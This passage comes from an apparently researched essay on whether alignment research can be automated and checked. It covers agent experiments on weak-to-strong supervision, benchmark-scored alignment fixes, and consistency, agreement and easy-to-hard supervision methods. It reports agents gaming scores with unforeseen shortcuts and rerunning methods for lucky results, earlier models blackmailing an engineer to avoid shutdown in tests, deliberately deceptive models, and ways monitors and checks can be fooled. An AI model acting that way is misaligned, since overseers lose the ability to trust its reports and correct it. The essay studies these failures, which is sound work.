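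Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. They proposed ideas, wrote the code, trained models and shared their findings on a forum. The true labels stayed on a separate server, which returned only a PGR for each set of predictions. After 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, the agents had reached a PGR of 0.97, so the strong model did almost as well as it would have with true labels.

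Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still got almost three times the human score.

The comparison favours the agents somewhat. They worked far more hours than the two people and could submit predictions as often as they liked, so 0.97 is the best of many attempts on the same test questions. Their results on other subjects are better evidence. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 for checking mathematical answers and 0.47 for checking code. Another of the top methods reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. The researchers also used one of the agents' best ideas to train Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own systems, which improved performance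 by half a point, within the noise.

The two failures seem to have a similar cause. The method that failed on code relied heavily on the strong model's unaided answers, which were much worse on code than on mathematics. At production scale, the model's own preferences between answers were too weak to correct the faulty labels. Wen and colleagues suspect a better technique could have drawn out stronger preferences, but they tried only one.

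The agents also raised their scores with shortcuts that none of the researchers had predicted. When the researchers blocked one, the agents found others. Some shortcuts even worked on the harder questions that the researchers had set aside to test whether a method generalised. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught and recommend testing any such method on entirely new datasets.

### Ten alignment failures

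The second experiment is closer to what a company does before it releases a model. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. They chose these problems partly because Bowkis and colleagues worry that flawed human judgement will let an agent's errors through. Chen and colleagues argue that, for these problems, a benchmark score determines whether a fix works, rather than a fallible person's judgement.

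Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any results, and AI monitors checked that the code matched the paper and broke no rules. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour. Three to five benchmarks measured each failure, and for each benchmark the researchers calculated

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

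The researchers combined the shares with a geometric mean, which scores uneven progress lower than an ordinary average does. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. If a method makes no progress on one benchmark, its total is zero. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

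The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). The researchers then checked them in three ways that the agents had not been optimising for:

- On a benchmark that the agents had never seen, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures.
- In audits by Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, the chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison.
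- The gains held on larger models, which were 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals. The largest step was for power seeking, and for deception it was 4.5 times.

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. They proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts per failure. The size of the lead also depends on whether the agents are compared with the average human idea or the best one. On deception, the human ideas closed 20% of the gap on average and the agents' methods closed 85%, but according to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents'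 best method was only 20% ahead of the best human proposal.

The researchers also started 30 runs from the human ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. So on these problems, people's suggestions about what to try added little, though people had already contributed a good deal by choosing the ten failures and the benchmarks.

In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. This resembles the plan in which each generation of models aligns the next, but the early Opus 4.8 was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. The agents were also optimising the Petri score this time, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

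A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that the agents tried in the main experiments. In most of these cases, the agent had rerun an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

### Choosing experiments with and without the score

Both studies measure the final result, which depends on coding speed and the number of attempts as well as good judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tries to isolate the judgement. In its eight tasks, the model under test only chooses which experiments to run and interprets the results, while the same second model always writes and runs the code. The tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts.

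One study measures judgement by how much computing time it saves. If an expert needs 30 hours of GPU time to reach some score and a model reaches it in 15, the model's compute multiplier is 2. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used their best attempt on each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A model run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

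The models were still worse than experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

In a further test on four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function and the data for checking progress, and told the model only that a hidden score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts the models were compared with had been able to see their scores. The models almost always responded by building their own tests, but Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real score poorly.

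This is one of the few experiments to take the score away from an AI researcher. The result is fairly encouraging for the newer model, which lost about half its efficiency but still made progress. However, Jaffe and Sherburn still needed the hidden score to discover that some of the models' own tests were bad. They also chose the problems, and note that TasteVal doesn't measure the ability to pick problems worth solving.

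*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests something closer to that ability. It asks models which of two AI safety research proposals is better. No score exists for this, so it uses the preferences of experienced researchers, who talked through their disagreements, and keeps only the judgements they felt strongly about. Even then, people agree with each other on an estimated 77% of the 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the human preference on 60%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

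### From scored problems to unscored ones

Anthropic chose the weak-to-strong problem because it has a single objective measure of success, and acknowledges that most alignment problems lack one. It also chose the problem because, if agents found a much better way to learn from a weak supervisor and it worked across many subjects, Anthropic could use it to train models that judge fuzzier work. Wen and colleagues call this bootstrapping.

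Anthropic gives the example of scoping research projects. Suppose researchers label some project plans as well or badly scoped, making mistakes as the weak model did. They then use the agents' method to train a strong model on these labels. If the method works as well as it did on chat answers, the strong model will judge project plans better than the researchers do. It can then score the plans that other agents write, which makes a fuzzy task measurable.

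To know whether this had worked, the researchers would need to measure the new judge's accuracy. They had true labels for that in the original experiment, but for project plans they have only their own labels, and a judge that had copied all their mistakes would match those perfectly. They could let agents improve their plans until the judge scores them highly, but a bad judge can also give high scores. It would be circular to rely only on the judge's own scores, or those of its teachers, as evidence that the judge is accurate.

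One can avoid the circle by treating the scored subjects as a sample. A method that works on chat answers, mathematics, code and a dozen other subjects will probably work on the next one, even if nobody can check that it does. Cotra makes the same argument for sandwiching with a weak model in place of the non-experts. The weakness in both cases is that research plans differ from mathematical answers in the same respect that makes them hard to score.

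The sample is still small and the results vary a lot. The second method succeeded on mathematics and then failed on code, so anyone who had tested it only on mathematics would have approved it. The researchers also allowed themselves to adjust a method's settings for each new subject, and a laboratory with no score to guide it would have to choose them some other way. The apparent cause of the failures is more worrying, because these methods seem to need a strong model that already has fairly good judgement, and Fable 5's 60% suggests that models' judgement of safety research is still weak.

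Two experiments could test the hope directly. Researchers could have people with little experience label the pairs of proposals in TASTE, train a model on those labels with the agents' best method, and see whether it matches the experienced researchers' preferences more closely than the labellers do. Or they could have the new judge rank project plans from finished research, then wait to see which results other teams can replicate. Either test would be informative because the answers come from a source that wasn't used to train the judge. The first, a sandwiching experiment, can't detect judgement better than that of the experienced researchers. The second could, but it would take years and works only for questions that later research will settle.

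### The judgement goes into the score

In a sandwiching experiment, overseers practise judging whether work is good. When a program scores the work instead, nobody gets this practice, because somebody has already decided what counts as good, usually before seeing any of the work. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing ideas to designing the tests.

Judging a benchmark may be easier than judging a thousand research reports, because a laboratory can examine one benchmark at length and ask many people to look for faults in it. But all the work that relies on a flawed measure inherits the flaw, as Bowkis and colleagues warned. Some of the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used also rely on a language model to grade free-form answers, so their scores still depend on a fallible judge.

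*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows how a score can improve without the thing it stands for improving. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved very badly in tests built on fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The obvious remedy was to train a model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well. The first version cut misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning cut it to about 3%.

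Training on these dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. The researchers call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. A low score after such training is hard to interpret, and Cotra makes the same complaint about the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

Training on very different material generalised better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These conversations produced the same improvement on the original test with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did best on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour.

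An agent that saw only the original test would have had no reason to prefer the second kind of training, except that it needed less data. The researchers preferred it because they had a second measure and thought the dilemmas were a symptom of a broader problem. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that when they let agents optimise a single benchmark, the gains didn't generalise. Several varied benchmarks and a hidden one are clearly better than one. But someone has to decide whether they are varied enough, and agents have no score to improve for a failure that nobody has thought to measure.

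Cotton-Barratt raises the possibility that people are better at designing training that leads to aligned systems than at measuring whether a system is aligned. If so, agents that maximized the best available alignment scores could produce a worse system than people would by following their best guess about how to train one.

### When a computer has checked the proof

Benchmark scores are only proxies, and the problem may be that they aren't strict enough. Mathematics has a much stricter check in proof assistants such as Lean, where someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language and a small program checks every step. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the definitions, however clever or strange its author was.

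On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results, and all four papers came with Lean proofs. Three support the security of these methods. The fourth describes a new quantum attack on a kind of lattice problem that underlies two widely used US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

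The urgent question for anyone who relied on those standards was whether they were still safe, and a panel of cryptographers took it up. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack takes roughly

*n*^(poly(*k*) × log *n*)

steps, where *n* is the size of each structured component of the lattice, *k* is the number of components, and poly(*k*) is some polynomial in *k*. If *k* stays the same and *n* grows, the attack gets harder much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. But the two standards keep *n* at 256 and become more secure by raising *k*. Against even their smallest versions, the panel put the cost far above 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, which is vastly more than earlier attacks need.

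A company deciding what to do needs to know both that the theorem is correct and that it doesn't break the standards. Anthropic's own paper had also said that the attack was impractical against them. The panel found it harder to judge what comes next. It expects somebody to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new encryption, choose the highest security level they can, and combine methods that rest on different mathematics. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, thought experts and standards bodies would need weeks or months to work out the consequences.

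People also have to check that the formal theorem is the one they care about. Lean verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the claim in the paper. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers' claims when the papers came out.

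Cryptography is a favourable case because cryptographers have spent decades on formal definitions of security, and many people can read a new result. Alignment researchers who wanted to prove that a model is honest would first have to define honesty for a neural network, and a machine-checked proof would not help them if that definition were poor.

### What people do with the time they save

Supporters of scored research mostly accept that it can't replace judgement about what to measure, but they argue that it gives people more time for that judgement. Wen and colleagues point out that every hour a researcher spends on a well-specified problem is an hour not spent on vaguer, riskier ones that need a person more. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same case for what it calls "number-go-up tasks". Anyone can check the result of such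 a task, so a laboratory can give it even to an AI system it doesn't trust, while people build threat models, design new measures and interpret surprising results. Agents were also much cheaper in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a human researcher.

This is a good argument for automating scored work now. Doing so also changes the work left for people, who will have to build new benchmarks because agents that produce hundreds of methods a week will quickly exhaust the existing ones. This division of work depends on people staying better than AI systems at choosing what to measure. Wen and colleagues suggest that many cheap attempts may make up for a lack of research taste, but that only works where a score can be used to identify the best attempt. If agents produced a thousand proposals for how to define honesty, someone would still have to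 read and judge them.

frmsaul lists some problems that are hard to turn into a number. One is whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, which is also what a laboratory most needs to know about any method of oversight.

These experiments only partly meet the transfer conditions. Their answer keys are mostly independent because the labels and benchmarks existed before the agents started, but repeated submissions and AI graders reduce that independence. The work is only partly open-ended, since the agents can try any approach but can't question the goal. The condition that an overseer should lack skill barely applies, because nobody in either study had to supervise the agents' research without knowing the score. The weak model in the first study is a supervisor, but it is part of the problem the agents are solving.

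The experiments do best on the condition about errors, which is the hardest one for the other designs to meet. The shortcuts appeared because capable agents were optimizing an imperfect measure, not because anyone planted them or told the agents to deceive. Errors would get past the reviewers of superhuman research in the same way. The researchers who built the first experiment had tried to make it hard to cheat, but they didn't foresee what the agents would do. They caught the shortcuts they know about because they could understand the agents' work.

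## Supervision from consistency, agreement and easy cases

When nobody can follow an AI system's research, people may still learn something about it from how it was produced. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay from April 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes judging a piece of research from judging the process that produced it. A physicist can judge a string theory textbook by checking its arguments, but most other people have to rely on the authors' reputation and on whether other physicists reviewed the book.

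People usually combine the two kinds of evidence. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't make up such a story. If Bob were superintelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence. In another example, a manager can catch a programmer's honest mistakes but not deliberately hidden bugs. The review is still good enough if there are separate reasons to think the programmer isn't hiding anything.

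Researchers often have such reasons to trust a human colleague but may lack them for an AI system. They need these reasons more as they become less able to judge the work itself. Carlsmith doubts, for instance, that a large team of average crowd workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they divided the task and listened to AI systems debating it.

Some supervision methods don't require known answers to the hard task. They rely on whether a model's answers are consistent, whether several models agree, or how well a model does on easier tasks. A laboratory using one of these methods would be trusting the method itself, because it couldn't check the model's answers to the hard task.

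### Consistency

Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022, looks for a model's knowledge in its activations, the numbers that its neural network computes as it reads a text. Researchers take a yes-or-no question and write two versions, one that ends with "yes" and one that ends with "no". Exactly one version is true. They then train a probe, a simple formula that turns the activations for each version into a probability that the version is true. Nobody tells the probe which one is true. Training only makes this loss as small as possible over many questions:

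[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

Here p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two versions. The first term is zero when they add up to 1, as they should for contradictory statements. A probe could make the first term zero by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. Two probabilities of 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, while 0.95 and 0.05 have a loss of 0.05² = 0.0025.

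Truth takes opposite values on the two versions, but so do other features. Suppose each prompt also mentions what someone called Alice thinks the answer is. One probe tracks truth and another tracks Alice's opinion:

| Correct answer | Alice's answer | Truth probe: p(yes), p(no) | Alice probe: p(yes), p(no) | Loss for each probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.0025 |
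| No | Yes | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Yes | No | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| No | No | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.0025 |

The two probes have the same loss on every question, although the Alice probe is right only half the time. A probe that tracked falsehood would also have a loss of 0.0025 while getting every question wrong. A probe could also get a low loss by tracking the final word, so researchers first subtract the average activations for each ending.

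This failure happens in practice. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues in which the method picked out a character's opinion instead of the right answer. The paper also lists human beliefs among the features that a model might represent more prominently than truth. A probe that picked out human beliefs would be especially hard to notice, because it would go wrong only on questions that people would also get wrong.

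A newer method, internal coherence maximisation, demands more than consistency between two versions of a statement. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label a whole set of examples, while a search procedure kept revising the labels to raise

α × (how well the model predicts each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions)

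where α sets the balance between the two parts. Suppose the model labels as true both "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests". Each label makes the other easier to predict, because both fit the same idea of harmlessness. The penalty for contradictions stops the search from simply giving every example the same label. The researchers then trained the model on the labels it had produced.

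| Accuracy | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximisation | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the better chatbot answer | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowd workers' labels) |

The method nearly matched training on correct labels and beat training on crowd workers' labels. It also worked on a task that models do better than people, picking which of two blog posts a man had written. It reached 80%, about the same as training on the correct labels, while five human annotators averaged 60%. The researchers could score a model that outperformed people because the bloggers had stated their own gender, which makes this one of the few cases in which the answer key didn't depend on anyone being able to do the task.

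But when Wen, Ankner and colleagues defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, the method did no better than guessing. The method can only bring out a concept already prominent in the model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a similar explanation for its success, which is that coherent labels are the ones to which the pretrained model assigns the highest probability. A model trained on a lot of mathematics probably has a clear concept of a correct solution. It is less obvious that a model has a clear concept of good evidence that another model is safe, or that this concept would differ from what alignment researchers already believe.

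### Agreement

Peer prediction scores a model by how well its answers help predict other models' answers. Game theorists developed it to get people to answer honestly when nobody can check their answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied it to language models.

In the slides for their presentation at ICLR, Qiu and colleagues introduce it with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn before it gets back to where it started? The obvious answer is three, but the correct answer is four, because going around the larger circle adds a turn. Someone who knows this can guess that most people will say three, while someone who says three is unlikely to expect anyone to say four. An onlooker who knows no geometry could use that difference to work out whom to trust. (The question appeared in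 a 1982 American college entrance exam, and the examiners got it wrong.)

In the version for language models, several models answer a question and another model, which can be much weaker, acts as the predictor. Model A's score for its effect on predictions of model B is

log P(B's answer, given A's answer) − log P(B's answer)

If the predictor gives B's answer a probability of 0.2 beforehand and 0.6 after seeing A's answer, A scores log 3 ≈ 1.10. If the probability falls to 0.1 instead, A scores −0.69. Each model's total score includes its scores against all the other models. The theory shows that if all participants start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, no model can raise its expected score by answering dishonestly while the others are honest. If their starting beliefs differ, this still holds approximately when the group is large and varied enough.

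Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it on peer prediction scores. The retraining recovered most of the model's lost accuracy, although the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Peer prediction could also pick out deceptive models more than 100 times the predictor's size, whereas a model that judged the answers directly did worse than guessing against deceivers 5 to 20 times its size. The peer prediction results are encouraging because most methods of oversight get worse as the gap in ability grows. They also held up for a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

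However, the method rewards a model for reporting what it believes, even if that belief is wrong. Suppose all but one of the models believe that the circle turns three times. The predictor might give "three" a probability of 0.7 at first, 0.9 after seeing another model say three, and 0.4 after seeing a model say four. A model that says three scores 0.25 for each model it helps to predict, and the one that correctly says four scores −0.56. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues mention the related problem that a model has no incentive to report something nobody else knows. A superhuman researcher's best work might consist of such findings. Qiu and colleagues suggest making the group larger and more diverse, but call this more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

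Coordinated dishonesty is also a problem. In one test with four models, deception scored higher than honesty once two of the models were deceptive. This mostly did not happen with a smaller predictor. The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 across areas of mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

Today's models share many errors, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. The researchers estimate that the three together provided only as much evidence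 as 1.4 independent judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. When models got a question wrong, they usually chose the same wrong option.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that consensus among models can do better than models trained to grade each step of an argument. But its mathematical account includes a minimum error rate that no measure of agreement can detect, because sometimes every model gives the same wrong answer.

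Researchers can detect some shared errors without an answer key by combining agreement with consistency. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked pairs of models about contradictory claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they have certainly made the same mistake. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the check can't distinguish them from two models that are right. In the paper's illustration, two models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs and also accept the true one in 6 of those, so the check finds 6 shared errors and misses 4.

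Training a model to be consistent can make consistency checks less useful. The model stops contradicting itself, so nearly all its remaining errors are ones the checks miss.

### Easy cases

A laboratory could also train a model on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones, which is called easy-to-hard generalisation. Researchers can test this hope on tasks where people can still check the results. In Carlsmith's example, people can judge physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not at level 3. Researchers train a model only on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to expect that training on levels 1 and 2 would carry over to level 3. Weak-to-strong experiments provide similar evidence.

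Canavan and colleagues tested this approach together with consistency methods. They trained a probe on an easy task, comparing numbers, and tested it on judging maths solutions, political claims and computer commands. They thought earlier tests had been too easy, because real tasks would present three challenges that the usual datasets lack.

| Challenge | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Something else is more prominent than truth | Maths solutions, one of which a character in the prompt endorses at random | Most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy |
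| | Political claims to classify as true or false | Nearly all methods sorted them by political leaning |
| The training examples are nearly all of one kind | Computer commands, 99% or 100% of them safe | Only the probe trained on easy cases scored above 0.75, and only with the larger model |
| Some questions have no clear answer | Maths solutions mixed with political opinions | Methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths |

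The score for computer commands is the probability that a method ranks a random safe example above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. The probe trained on comparing numbers scored a fairly good 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but a poor 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model. The summary *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* reports that one method marked every liberal opinion as correct in the test with political opinions.

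As remedies, they also tried combining many unsupervised probes, hoping that at least one had found truth, and combining consistency with training on easy cases, hoping that the easy cases would rule out irrelevant features. Each sometimes helped. For example, one kind of combined probe judged the political claims by their truth instead of their leaning, but it still made a similar mistake with online comments. No method was reliable on all three challenges.

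Canavan and colleagues didn't test every method, and they replaced internal coherence maximisation with a technique that takes less compute and had given similar labels in earlier work. Some of their datasets are also artificial. But they discovered the failures only because they had the right answers for a separate set of test examples. No such answers would exist for a task such as catching AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. They warn that a method's inadequacy "may remain silent until the method fails catastrophically".

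In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues present this as a general problem. They call the easy task a training proxy and the task that matters the true task. To learn whether skill at the proxy carries over, a laboratory has to evaluate performance on the true task or understand generalisation well enough to predict it. People can't yet do either reliably for the fuzzy parts of alignment research. Some people argue that models already generalise from tasks with checkable answers to fuzzy ones such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people are good judges of writing, so developers can train models on it directly.

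A proxy could still save effort if there were a slow way to evaluate the true task. For example, a laboratory might use weeks of careful debate to check a small sample of an agent's judgements. This would be far too slow for training but enough to show whether training on the proxy had worked.

### Where the known answers came in

Researchers used known answers to develop most of these methods as well as to test them. Contrast-consistent search can't tell which of its probe's two outputs means "true", so both Canavan and colleagues and Wen, Ankner and colleagues used known answers to decide. They also used known answers to choose which layer of the network to read. A few questions with obvious answers would be enough to interpret the probe's outputs, but choosing the layer is harder because the best layer for easy questions may not be the best one for research.

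For peer prediction, Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several models as predictors on tasks with known answers and keeping the best. In one comparison, a predictor with half a billion parameters gave higher scores to correct answers (a correlation of 0.19), but one with 7 billion gave higher scores to wrong ones (−0.16).

Internal coherence maximisation needed the least help, since Wen, Ankner and colleagues adjusted its main setting without looking at any correct labels. They still needed labels to find out whether the method worked, and the results were so good that they suspected a mistake. They ran it again on a copy of the data without labels, and one of them independently reproduced the findings with different code. A laboratory using the method on superhuman research would have no accuracy figure to prompt such checks.

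The tests of these methods do fairly well on the transfer condition of independence, since neither the bloggers' gender nor the solution to a maths problem depends on the model under test. The peer prediction test also does well on skill, because a predictor with 135 million parameters couldn't have answered many of the questions itself. It is also the most open-ended test. The models wrote several hundred words of reasoning, although the questions had definite answers, while the other methods mostly sorted statements into true and false.

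Errors are again the main difficulty. Canavan and colleagues come closest to this condition with their endorsed maths solutions, because training on human approval could teach a model to prefer whatever people already think. But the endorsements were random, so they often conflicted with answers the researchers knew. In superhuman research, the most dangerous errors would be mistaken beliefs that people and models share, and researchers would have no known answers that contradict them.

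### Handing over in small steps

If a method works on today's models, a laboratory could try to keep the next step small enough that the method still works. Bowkis and colleagues describe such a plan, in which each generation of AI helps people assess the next. Cotra's argument about overseers at several levels of skill gives some reason to expect each step to resemble the last.

Small chances of error still add up. Suppose there are ten assessments, each right with probability 0.95 and independent of the others. The probability that all ten are right is

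0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

For a 95% chance that all ten steps are right, each would have to be about 99.5% reliable. Using smaller steps helps only if they are reliable enough to make up for there being more of them. Twenty steps that are each 97.5% reliable have about a 60% chance of all being right, roughly the same as ten steps that are each 95% reliable.

The assessments wouldn't really be independent, because a mistaken one would leave a misaligned agent helping to assess its successor, which would make further mistakes more likely. There is also no obvious way to measure the 95%. A laboratory could check the early assessments against what people know about those models, but the later ones would concern models that people can't evaluate.

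Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because he would automate some kinds of research before others. He thinks much of alignment research resembles ordinary science, in which people can run experiments and check predictions. He would automate that part first and use it to test evaluation methods, which could then help with conceptual research. People could also keep evaluating the work after AI systems matched the best researchers, and step in when they found a problem.

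### Reading a model's internals

A laboratory could support each step with evidence from inside the model. In the extreme case Carlsmith describes, people could tell from a model's internals what it was trying to do, so they would know that it was doing its best even if they couldn't judge its research. Weaker tools might at least rule out certain kinds of deception, although a scheming model might be able to manipulate their results.

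Present tools are far from that. Gorbett and colleagues compared models' answers with probe readings of their activations. At matched acceptance rates, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims when answering, and both probes in a pair accepted 9.1%. The probes shared fewer errors because each was more accurate, but their errors were as correlated as those in the answers. Using models from different families reduced the correlation but did not reliably reduce the number of shared errors.

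The researchers then trained a detector to find shared errors among the claims that both models accepted. It scored 0.82 on the kinds of claims it was trained on and 0.64 to 0.66 on new kinds, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes were also trained on claims whose truth people knew, so reading a model's internals involves the same generalization from easy cases to hard ones.

Better tools would help most against deliberate deception, as with the programmer who might be hiding bugs, and less with honest mistakes. If a model believed that its successor was safe because of a flawed experiment, its internals would show this belief, but people would still have to find out whether it was true.
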